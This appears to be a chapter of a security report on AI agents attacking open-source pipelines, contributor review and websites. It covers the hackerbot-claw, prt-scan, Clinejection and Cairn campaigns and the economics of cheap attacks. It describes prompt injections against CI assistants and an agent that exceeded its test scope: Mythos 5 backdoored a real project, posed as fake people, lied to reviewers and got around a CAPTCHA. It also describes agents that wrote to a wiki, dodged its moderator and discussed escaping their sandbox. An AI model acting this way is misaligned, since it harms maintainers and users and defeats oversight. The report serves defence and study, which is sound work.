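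GitHub has two main triggers for pull requests. The ordinary one, `pull_request`, takes the workflow file from the submitted change, so a stranger may have written the job's instructions as well as the code. GitHub therefore withholds secrets and write access when the change comes from a fork (an outsider's own copy of the project). The second trigger, `pull_request_target`, takes the workflow file from the project itself and can give the workflow access to the project's secrets. This is fine for adding a label or posting a comment, but if the workflow fetches and runs the stranger's code, the stranger gets the project's privileges. Security researchers call this misconfiguration a "pwn request".

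A related mistake is to copy text that a stranger chose, such as a file name, directly into a command, because the system may then run part of the text as code.

Some projects need to run outside code with access to credentials, despite the risk. GitHub (2026) gives the example of a workflow that can test submitted code only with a login to a private package store. The published advice for all other projects is to run outside code only under the ordinary trigger. In its March security roadmap, GitHub (2026) suggested that organisations could ban the privileged trigger altogether.

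The weakness was well known long before 2026, but an attacker had to read a project's workflow files to find it, and most projects weren't worth the effort. An AI agent can read those files with little effort from the attacker, so more projects become worth checking. Carlini and colleagues make a similar argument about obscure software.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

On 27 February 2026, a week-old GitHub account named hackerbot-claw began attacking the pipelines of well-known open-source projects. Its profile described an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026) published *hackerbot-claw*, the first report on the campaign, for the security company StepSecurity. He found that the account also claimed to scan projects and test them for flaws using an index of nine classes of pipeline weakness, divided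 into 47 patterns.

| Target | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner | Code ran; the attacker stole a powerful token and took over the repository |
| awesome-go, a popular directory of Go software | Code ran; the attacker sent a token with write access to an outside server |
| Akri, a cloud-computing project | Code ran |
| A Datadog code scanner | Code ran; the attacker added a harmless commit on a new branch |
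| A Microsoft AI project | Code probably ran |
| RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust | The pipeline ran part of the attacker's input, which then failed because of an encoding error |
| ambient-code/platform | The project's AI reviewer refused the attack |

Trivy suffered by far the most damage. Cohen (2026) reports in *Hackerbot-Claw*, an analysis for Pillar Security, that the vulnerable workflow loaded one of its build steps from the files submitted in a pull request, even though a comment in the workflow said it never executed code from pull requests. The token it exposed worked across Aqua Security's organisation, not just in that job. In under 45 minutes the attacker had defaced the project's front page, made the repository private, deleted 97 releases and published a malicious extension for code editors under Aqua Security's name. Making the repository private also permanently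 erased its roughly 32,000 stars, which are bookmarks GitHub users add to show interest in a project.

The extension tried to start any AI coding assistants on the developer's computer with their permission checks turned off, and prompted them to collect passwords and keys. Cohen found no confirmed victims. Aqua Security removed the extension, restored the repository and published a clean release.

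Trivy was apparently attacked again in March. In *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks*, Trent (2026) writes that Aqua Security didn't replace all its exposed credentials, and that on 19 March attackers put malicious code behind most version labels of two Trivy build tools. Other projects' pipelines fetched these tools by label and ran the code. Trent attributes both the March attack and the February token theft to a group called TeamPCP, whereas Sharma and Cohen attribute the February theft to hackerbot-claw. Either the same people used both names or more than one attacker found the same vulnerability. Trent was writing in a personal newsletter months later, so the two investigations are better evidence about the February theft.

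### Three sets of numbers

The investigators measured the campaign differently. Datadog's account comes from Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*.

| | Sharma (StepSecurity) | Cohen (Pillar Security) | Hamsen and colleagues (Datadog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 21 February to 2 March | 37 hours on 27 and 28 February | 27 February to 2 March |
| Targets | At least 7 repositories | 6 repositories | 9 repositories, 6 organisations |
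| Pull requests | 12 or more | – | 16, plus 2 issues and 8 comments |
| Attacks that ran code | "At least 4", "at least 6" and 5 of 7 | 5 successful attacks, of which 3 are clearly confirmed | Confirmed for Datadog's own repository |
| Who was acting | An autonomous bot | A person using an LLM to carry out the work | An AI agent |

Datadog's totals for the account's activity are probably the most reliable, because its team used the account's GitHub activity log, which was still available after the account was gone. The dates Cohen gives leave out the attack on RustPython on 2 March. Sharma's start earlier because he includes scanning.

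Counts of successful attacks differ mostly because they define success differently. There is good evidence that code ran at four targets: Trivy, awesome-go, Akri and Datadog, which has confirmed it. The count rises to five with the Microsoft project, where Sharma thinks code likely ran but Cohen calls this unconfirmed. It rises to six with RustPython if a command that starts and then fails counts as a success.

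Of the projects where the attacker's code ran, only Trivy is known to have suffered serious harm. The awesome-go token allowed changes to one of GitHub's most popular repositories, but it expired after about an hour, and Cohen couldn't establish whether anyone had used it.

### Who ran the account

The claims about the agent's model and autonomy come from the account itself. Sharma largely accepts them. Cohen's report calls it highly likely in its summary that the agent operated autonomously, but concludes that a person chose the targets and made the strategic decisions while an LLM wrote and submitted the attacks.

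Cohen's evidence for automation is mostly timing. For example, the account copied one project and uploaded its first change 11 seconds later. A person couldn't type the change that fast but could prepare it in advance and have a script upload it, so the timing is evidence of automation but not specifically of AI.

Some evidence suggests that a human was involved. Someone had started the account's profile workflow by hand ten times, in four sessions that fell into two daily windows. Half an hour after the Trivy theft, the account began updating its public profile much less often. A person might do this to attract less attention, though an agent could have done the same. No outsider has seen the instructions the account's operator gave the model. The profile also asked for donations, which may have given the operator a reason to exaggerate the agent's autonomy.

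The account's behaviour at awesome-go resembles the adaptive loop described earlier. After several failures, one pull request ran code, and 11 minutes later the account submitted a version that also stole the token. A person, an agent or the two together could have made that decision. In any case, the project faced an attacker that could respond to the result of each attempt within minutes.

### The prt-scan campaign

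Nine days after the attack on RustPython, a second, much less careful campaign began trying to attack many more projects. The researcher Charlie Eriksen identified it publicly on 2 April. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* traced it back to 11 March, linking six accounts by their related email addresses and nearly identical pull requests. The pull requests all targeted workflows that used the privileged trigger.

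The first account opened ten pull requests, while the last opened over 475 in 26 hours, starting two minutes after it was created. SafeDep's *prt-scan* gives a lower figure of at least 256 for the last account, perhaps because SafeDep counted while the campaign was still going. Even the higher figure averages about 18 an hour, far below GitHub's hourly limit on creating content.

Wiz analysed more than 450 attempts and found that under 10% succeeded. Most of the successful attempts hit small hobby projects and exposed only GitHub's temporary tokens. But the attacker also stole some credentials for cloud services and compromised at least two packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. Both packages had the same maintainer, and the attack affected 106 versions.

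The evidence that prt-scan used AI is indirect. Wiz points to its speed, which an ordinary script could match, and to attack code tailored to each project's programming language and test tools. But Wiz concluded that the campaign showed "automation, not understanding". The tailoring was often poor, and some Python projects received a build file meant for Rust. Much of the attack code also tried to do things that the stolen tokens seldom had permission to do.

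This suggests a program that used a model to write code but did little or nothing to check the results and choose a better next step. If so, prt-scan wasn't an AI agent in the full sense. It still made an unskilled attacker more productive, because submitting hundreds of poor attempts took almost no effort and a few worked.

Fairly ordinary settings blocked the attack at the larger projects, including Sentry, OpenSearch and NixOS. They each used some combination of approving first-time contributors by hand, limiting who could start a workflow and running workflows only when particular files changed. These settings don't depend on recognising an AI or its code.

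### AI assistants that read strangers' text

Many projects now use an AI assistant in the pipeline to sort issues or review pull requests. Hamsen and colleagues count more than 10,000 public workflows that use Anthropic's Claude Code this way. The assistant has to read text written by strangers, so an attacker can attempt a prompt injection by putting instructions in that text in the hope that the assistant will follow them.

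In a conventional pipeline, a stranger's text can run as a command only if the workflow contains a mistake. An assistant that can run commands makes this possible even if the rest of the workflow is sound. Cline's *Post-mortem* describes what followed when the company behind Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, set up such an assistant in December 2025. Anyone on GitHub could open an issue, and Claude, which could run commands on the build machine, would analyse it.

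Khan's *Clinejection* describes how he found the flaw later that month. In his tests on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the injected instructions every time. The assistant's job had limited permissions and couldn't publish anything, but it shared a cache (a store of files that later jobs reuse) with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the assistant could put malicious files in the cache, wait for the release job to load them, and steal the publishing credentials.

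Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company, without success. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. It then tried to replace its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February, someone used the token that was still active to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. That version stayed up for about eight hours.

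The release installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on users' computers without asking them. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The headline slightly overstates what happened, because some machines may have downloaded the release more than once and OpenClaw wasn't malicious. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs called the overall impact low, according to The Hacker News (2026), but the attacker could have used the same token to publish much more harmful software.

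It's less certain how the attacker got the token. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* traces the theft to someone who found Khan's test before he published it and used the same flaw. Khan found signs of tampering with Cline's cache between 31 January and 3 February, and considers the issue assistant the most obvious way in, but not a proven one. The attacker may well have been a person working without an agent, and the AI that mattered in this case was the one Cline had installed.

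### When the assistant refused

Hackerbot-claw also tried prompt injection. At ambient-code/platform, it replaced the file of project instructions that Claude Code reads before reviewing a change. The new instructions told Claude to alter the project's front page and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused and warned the maintainers. Twelve minutes later, the account tried a subtler version that presented the instructions as the project's normal review policy. Claude refused again, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

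At Datadog, the account opened two issues aimed at a Claude assistant that assigns incoming issues to teams. One contained instructions to label every open issue, and the other contained instructions to change the file that lists who is responsible for the code. The assistant identified both as attacks and continued its normal work.

By Sharma's account, the ambient-code workflow let Claude read the project and post comments but not change files. If the model had been fooled, it could have posted a misleading review but couldn't have altered the code. Datadog had also kept important secrets away from its assistant. These limits are more encouraging than Sharma's conclusion that Claude's detection was the only defence that worked.

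Four refusals are also a small sample, since a model that obeyed one injection in ten would still refuse four in a row about two times in three. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests, in which an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5. Against the smaller Haiku 4.5, the chance was 58.4% with only ten attempts. Newer models may resist better, but an attacker who can open issues for free can make many attempts.

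The safer approach is to assume that an injection will eventually work. Datadog's team recommends giving the assistant only the tools it needs, running it where it can't reach secrets and checking its output as if a stranger had written it. If the assistant sorts issues, for example, a program can reject any answer that isn't one of a few permitted categories. An attacker who fools the model then seems to gain little, because the only effect is that an issue is put in the wrong category.

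### Screening changes with a language model

Datadog also uses LLMs to look for attacks. Its system, BewAIre, screens nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, most of them from the company's own staff. It runs each change, with some context, through two stages of LLM analysis, which label the change benign or malicious and give a reason. Security staff then examine the changes labeled malicious.

The timeline of the first hackerbot-claw attack shows both how fast this was and where it fell short:

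| Time on 27 February (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:26:25 | The account opens its first pull request |
| 05:26:42 | The pipeline runs the attacker's command, which fails |
| 05:26:58 | BewAIre alerts Datadog's staff |
| 05:44:30 | The account opens a second pull request |
| 05:44:45 | The pipeline runs the revised command |
| 05:46:45 | The attacker adds a harmless commit on a new branch |
| 16:28 | Datadog merges a fix |

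The alert came 33 seconds after the pull request, which is faster than any human reviewer could manage, but 16 seconds after the first command ran. Staff knew about the attack by the time a second attempt arrived 18 minutes later, but the workflow was still vulnerable. The fix took 11 hours, which is quick for most software projects but long enough for an agent to make many attempts.

Permissions did more to limit the damage. Datadog's rules prevented the attacker from changing the main branch or the version labels, and the job held no important secrets. A screening system would have to hold the pipeline until its check finished to prevent this kind of attack. That would delay every legitimate change by perhaps half a minute, which seems acceptable for changes from strangers.

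Datadog's account doesn't give a false-alarm rate. If BewAIre wrongly flagged 1% of changes, staff would get about 100 false alarms a week. That would be too many for a volunteer maintainer, though a company of Datadog's size could probably handle them. Datadog also has a commercial interest, since it sells the monitoring product that delivers the alerts, but it is unusually open about the attacker's code having run.

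### What GitHub changed

GitHub had begun tightening its pipelines before these campaigns. Its *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that the privileged trigger would use only the workflow on a project's default branch, so a project could fix a vulnerable workflow there without updating every old branch. GitHub went much further in 2026. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that many of the 2026 changes alter defaults instead of adding options, so they also reach maintainers who would not have heard of a new option.

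| Date (2026) | Change | Applies by default |
|---|---|---|
| May | npm can hold a new package version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor | No |
| June | The standard step for fetching code refuses common ways of loading a fork's pull request in privileged runs | Yes, with an opt-out |
| June | Many workflows that strangers can start may no longer write to the cache shared with more trusted workflows | Yes |
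| June | Administrators can restrict who and what may start a workflow | No |
| July | Dependabot, which proposes updates to the packages a project uses, waits three days before suggesting a new release, except for security fixes | Yes |
| July | GitHub holds suspicious workflow runs in public projects until a collaborator approves them | Yes |
| December | GitHub blocks the privileged pull-request trigger in public projects unless they allow it | Yes |

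The cache change, described in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), closes the route from Cline's issue assistant to its release job. Cline has since stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials and replaced its long-lived npm token with temporary credentials for each release. GitHub calls removing long-lived credentials the most useful thing a project can do against such attacks. Temporary credentials expire even if the project forgets to revoke them, so a thief can't keep using them.

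The June change to the fetching step targets the mistake made at Trivy and awesome-go. In July, projects using older supported versions received the change automatically, but only if they follow the latest release of a major version. Projects that had pinned the step to one exact version have to update it themselves. Many careful projects pin exact versions to protect against attacks like the one on Trivy's build tools in March, and that precaution delayed the June change for them.

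GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced the broadest change, blocking the privileged pull_request_target trigger by default, a month later than first planned. Every prt-scan attack relied on this trigger, as did the attacks on Trivy, awesome-go and RustPython. The new default would have stopped them all unless the projects had chosen to allow the trigger. But it doesn't block jobs triggered by comments, and hackerbot-claw started the vulnerable jobs at Akri, Microsoft and Datadog by commenting on a pull request. Those projects would still have needed to check who was commenting before running anything. Projects that depend on pull_request_target can also allow it again without fixing their workflows.

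The hold on suspicious runs deals with a different problem, in which an attacker uses a stolen credential to add a malicious workflow. GitHub (2026) requires the approval to come from someone with write access who is logged in through a browser, so a stolen access token isn't enough to approve a run. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) notes that GitHub hasn't disclosed how it identifies suspicious runs or how often it expects to be wrong. If most held runs are harmless, maintainers may get used to approving them without looking closely.

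## Human review of contributions and edits

Pipeline settings can keep a stranger's code away from a project's secrets while the pipeline tests it. Somebody still has to decide whether to merge the code or, on a wiki, whether to keep an edit.

Reviewers judge the content, but few have time to check every line, so they also look for signs of effort. A fix that works, an account with some history and patient answers to questions all suggest that a person has spent time on the project. An agent can now supply all three without its operator's attention.

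The best-known abuse of this trust, an attack on XZ Utils, took more than two years. In 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to the project, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Other accounts pressed its overworked volunteer maintainer to accept more help, and Jia Tan eventually became a co-maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. Ordinary review had little chance of stopping this because Jia Tan was by then one of the reviewers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor a month later while investigating why logins on a test machine took half a second too long.

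### The attack on myNetwork

In July 2026, an AI agent attempted something similar in 34 hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a hacking exercise in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and, as OpenAI did in its ExploitGym runs, switched off the usual cyber safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, there were 122 runs with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

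The worst case began after Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise in the intended way. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the agent noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub, and searched there for a project whose software the machine might download. It chose myNetwork, a small network-scanning program unrelated to the test, and planned to add malicious code to it and wait for the machine to install the update.

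The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) calls the agent's reasoning wrong at every step, but its pull request was well made, combining hidden malware with a working bug fix. If the maintainer had merged it, the malware could have reached other myNetwork developers and anyone who later installed the project.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, noticed the malware first. He was looking for projects to contribute to after more than 20 unsuccessful internship applications, according to a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026). When he posted a public warning, the agent replied from its first account that the code was harmless, then backed this up from a second account, posing as a German engineer called Lena Brandt. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5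 agent* adds that the agent rewrote the code and claimed to have left the malicious part in by accident after private testing.

Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion, and stood by his warning. The maintainer then closed the pull request "for security reasons". AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

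The agent had also emailed the maintainer and another developer, sometimes with malicious downloads, and hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant in an issue on a second project. Demir found that issue too.

The agent was hastier than Jia Tan. Its accounts were new, and it replaced its malware twice after people had objected to it. But it could supply a real bug fix, a supporting witness and a long argument without anyone having to spend a day on them. An operator who wanted to repeat the XZ attack could have an agent send honest fixes to many projects for a year before trying anything malicious. There is no public record of an agent doing this, though a good attempt would be hard to tell from ordinary help.

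### What one catch can show

AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the malicious code. Reuters gives more of the credit to Demir, a passer-by, and nobody knows what the maintainer would have done without Demir's warning. AISI concedes that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

Review caught this attempt, but one case isn't enough to estimate a detection rate. Reviewers who caught only one in 20 malicious submissions would still have a 5% chance of catching this one. Successful attacks also go uncounted until somebody discovers them, and Freund discovered the XZ backdoor partly by luck.

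The 17-to-two split in actions between the two models also calls for caution. The Hacker News calls it "a count, not a rate", because AISI hasn't shown that it tested the models under matching conditions. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one agent's connected efforts. Counting runs is a little better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Sol did so in one of 35. Even these runs weren't fully independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

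### Replaying the attack

Anthropic attributes part of the behaviour to instructions that mistakenly put the intended route off limits. But AISI found that agents sometimes targeted outsiders even when they had the instructions they needed. In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation into how much the behaviour was due to failures of alignment, meaning failures to act as intended and respect set limits. Anthropic published its own investigation the same day, which Constantin quotes as finding "a serious failure of alignment".

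AISI's full results are in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers returned to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet.

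With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run with 16 edits. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, in which case it attacked in three of 25 runs.

A maintainer arguing with a suspicious account would probably not have stopped Mythos 5 by explaining that real people would get hurt. The explicit prohibition worked much better, but it was in the model's own working notes, which an operator can control and a maintainer can't.

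Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming, on weak grounds, that the maintainer was part of the exercise. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human developers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported continuing the task.

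They also put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
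| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The low attack rates for newer Claude models may not hold outside of tests. These models more often suspected that somebody was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether they behaved better for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's rate may instead be too high. It stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might attack less often if it believed its surroundings were real.

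GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mainly because it met or expected obstacles, so it might behave worse on platforms without those obstacles. In one simulated run, Mythos 5 gave up after it couldn't get an email address or a GitHub account. In the real incident, a CAPTCHA on GitHub's sign-up page blocked its first attempts, and it got its accounts only after finding a way around the CAPTCHA.

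### Thousands of edits and one moderator

Wikis usually publish edits immediately and rely on moderators to remove bad ones later. This works as long as moderators can remove bad edits faster than vandals make them.

In May 2026, AI agents working on timed web-research tasks began using DseWiki, a German programming wiki, as a message board where they left one another answers. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The agents' operator had apparently meant them only to read the web, but they found a way to write to the wiki.

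*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the timeline that four independent researchers reconstructed. The agents started posting on 24 May, and a moderator noticed on 2 June. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. They stopped on 22 June, except for a brief return on 1 and 2 July. tbreak notes that Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits in total, while the researchers counted about 18,000 posts.

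The German wiki's moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one, tens of hours in total, according to Business Today (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed until late August, which is unfair to the moderator. At the height of the activity, the agents created about 400 pages a day and the moderator removed about 100, so each day of posting took four days to clean up. The agents also noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. The clean-up continued for five weeks after the main wave of edits stopped.

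The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is circumstantial but strong. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses, and around half of the agents chose names that suggested a link to the company. Reuters' sources also said OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. Fortune (2026) later reported the researchers had traced similar activity to 12 more websites.

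The agents made 13,000 edits in a week, which is only about 77 an hour, although Business Today describes their speed as superhuman. GitHub lets a single user create content more than six times as fast. A limit on each user would have helped even less, because the agents averaged about five posts per name. They used 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

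The moderator never caught up while the agents were active. Willison presumes that the edits stopped because OpenAI shut the agents down. Making such a quiet wiki read-only would have disrupted the community very little, if the moderator had the means to do it. A busy wiki would lose weeks of contributions if it closed for that long.

### The load from ordinary contributions

Reviewers also face more and more reports and code that people produce with AI and submit without meaning harm. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. He wrote in a July 2025 blog post, *Death by a thousand slops*, that about a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year were worthless AI text, and only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Three or four people each spent half an hour or more on every report. On those figures, the team spent at least 30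 person-hours for every real flaw it learned about.

By April 2026, Stenberg was getting far fewer worthless reports, but so many good ones that handling them took him hours every day. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, said that spring that the kernel's security list was getting between five and ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier, and that most were now correct.

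This makes a filter for AI-written text less useful. It could remove worthless reports, but it could also remove correct ones about flaws that attackers' agents might find too. Maintainers need to know whether a report is correct, and checking takes about as long as before. Overloaded reviewers are also more likely to miss a malicious change, or to accept help from a stranger, as XZ's maintainer did.

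### Raising the price of a contribution

Projects have responded mainly by making contributions harder to submit or less rewarding. Curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026, after its bounty programme had paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. This removes the financial incentive to submit dozens of guesses in the hope that one is right. However, it also ends rewards for honest researchers, and it would not stop an agent like the one at myNetwork, which was not working for payment.

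Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a vouching system called Vouch in February 2026. A newcomer can contribute only after somebody the project trusts has vouched for them, and projects can share their lists. Vouching makes it hard again for an attacker to start over under a new identity, because a new account doesn't come with a trusted person's approval. It would have hindered the agent at myNetwork and hackerbot-claw, the account that attacked several projects' build pipelines. But Jia Tan would have passed easily after two years of useful work. Shared lists could also spread one project's mistake to others.

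Other projects restrict outsiders more bluntly. In January 2026, the drawing tool project tldraw began automatically closing outsiders' pull requests. A month later, GitHub let all projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. GitHub also lets projects temporarily stop new accounts, or everyone who hasn't contributed before, from posting.

AI screening still lets anyone contribute, but is meant to reduce how much maintainers have to read. A model can look for duplicates, try to reproduce a bug or flag suspicious code, as Datadog's system does with pull requests. Demir used Claude in much the same way, but he had already found the malware himself and had run the code to check. A maintainer who relies on the model alone is exposed to its false alarms and its weakness to hidden instructions, and may read the contributions it passes less carefully.

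The main objection to restricting contributions is that it excludes honest newcomers, who look much like fake personas because they have recent accounts, no history and nobody to vouch for them. Supporters of the restrictions can fairly reply that volunteers do not owe strangers free labour, and that a project whose maintainer has burned out does not help newcomers. But projects find their future maintainers among people who start with a small fix. If fewer newcomers can contribute, more projects will depend on one tired maintainer, which is the weakness that Jia Tan exploited.

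Demir was also a newcomer trying to get involved. Allowing only earlier contributors to post would probably have kept the agent out of myNetwork, but it would also have prevented Demir, who exposed the agent, from posting. Restricting pull requests but leaving comments open would have let him speak if the agent had still found a way to submit its code. It would also have let Lena Brandt reply.

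## Attacks run by people with AI agents

Nobody wanted Mythos 5 to attack myNetwork, but criminals and spies want their agents to break in, and they have to choose which targets are worth attacking. That choice has protected most small websites, because attacking one by hand usually costs more than it earns.

### When an attack pays

An attack is worth attempting when

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what a success is worth to the attacker and c is the cost of one attempt. This is Herley's condition, described earlier, for a single target. Dividing by p gives V > c/p, so c/p is the smallest prize that justifies an attack.

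If a specialist costs $50 an hour, spends eight hours on each website and gets into one in ten, each attempt costs $400, so a success has to bring in more than $4,000 to make the attacks profitable. For an agent that costs $5 per attempt and has the same success rate, that threshold is $50. An agent that got into only one site in 50 would have a threshold of $250, so it would still make less valuable targets worth attacking.

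When attempts are cheap, attackers also have less need to choose targets well. Herley's attacker loses money because he can't tell valuable targets from worthless ones. Suppose one hacked shop in 20 yields $2,000 and the rest yield nothing. A successful attack is then worth $100 on average, which is far too little for the specialist but twice what the $5 agent needs. The agent's operator can therefore attack every shop without knowing in advance which ones are valuable.

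V is what remains after the attacker has paid to turn access into money, which agents may not have made much cheaper.

### Over 100 websites for about $5,000

The $5 and one-in-ten figures come from estimates of a real campaign. According to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents that autumn to break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had been monitoring his activity.

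The hacker used Cairn, a free program that gives AI agents a starting point and a goal. The agents post each fact they discover to a shared board, which they use to choose their next step. Operators control Cairn through a web panel, and some left theirs open to anyone. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre Fagerland (2026) describes more than 20 open panels that criminals were probably using. He links 14 of them, with over 1,100 attack projects, to one Chinese-speaking operation. Reuters attributes the campaign to a single hacker, whereas Fagerland also calls the operation a group.

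Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, dates the start of the campaign to 25 September. The hacker described his preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. About three weeks later, the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites. A successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours, so 100 of them took about 2,300 hours in total. Since three weeks is only about 500 hours, an average of four or five successful attacks were running at once, in addition to the failed ones.

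The hacker didn't pick the sites one by one either. Fagerland thinks software fed most of the tasks to the agents. A typical task covered online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia that had traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million and where a program had already confirmed that a visitor could place an order. A working checkout is an easily checked version of the observable sign that Herley's attacker lacks. This check also means that most of the targets were real businesses with customers, so the campaign is weaker evidence about hobby sites and village clubs.

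### How solid the $50 is

Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports that NorForge estimated an average cost of $5 per project, including failures, and a success rate of about 10%. A total of $5,000 for more than 100 breaches is slightly less than $50 each. NorForge acknowledges considerable uncertainty, and Fagerland couldn't see how much text the agents had processed, which is what the hacker paid for.

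The success rate is uncertain too, because in Cairn an AI model decides when it has reached the goal, and different operators set different goals. Fagerland himself confirmed some of the breaches by finding the attacker's access tools on the sites, but not all 100.

The table shows how much these doubts matter:

| Attacker | Cost per attempt (c) | Chance of success (p) | Prize needed (c/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
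| The specialist in the example above | $400 | 10% | $4,000 |
| Agents, on NorForge's estimates | $5 | 10% | $50 |
| Agents, if the cost were four times higher and half the successes false | $20 | 5% | $400 |

Even the pessimistic version needs a tenth of what the specialist needs. These figures exclude servers and the hacker's time, but those costs would be fairly small per attempt when spread over 1,200 attempts.

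The cost may still be falling. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports a test in which generally available models looked for a critical flaw in Chrome's V8 engine that wasn't in their training data. The best early model spent $350 without finding it. A later one found it for $43 in July, and by September 2026 the cost was about $4. Xint sells AI security testing. Its test covered only one flaw, and the models had to find it but not exploit it. The cost for websites could be falling faster or slower.

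### What the hacker got for it

Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents took. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the attack hit a separate site that held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a report about a website that one of its suppliers runs. Two smaller businesses also confirmed breaches, and other victims didn't reply.

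Fagerland believes the aim was to gain lasting access to shops and payment systems and make money from it later. So there is a rough estimate of c/p for this campaign but none of V, and no evidence yet that it made money. SharkNinja's support site suggests that some of the successes were worth almost nothing.

In September 2026, the Israeli firm Gambit Security documented agent-driven breaches at 25 companies, according to Claims Journal. Thieves took at least 600,000 credit card records, an average of at least 24,000 per company. If each breach cost $50, the thieves would have broken even by selling the cards for about a fifth of a cent each.

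A site owner may also lose data to people who had no part in the attack. The open panels displayed passwords and keys that the agents had stolen, so anyone who found a panel could have copied them. Radar Digital reports that NorForge found hundreds of secrets, and that an automated checker classified 11% of them as still valid.

Some of the attacks impressed Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly 30 years. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the main application, so they searched records for related systems and found a control panel reachable from the internet. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on its server. A skilled person could have done the same, but would be very unlikely to spend that long on each of 1,200 websites.

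### A second campaign with the same tool

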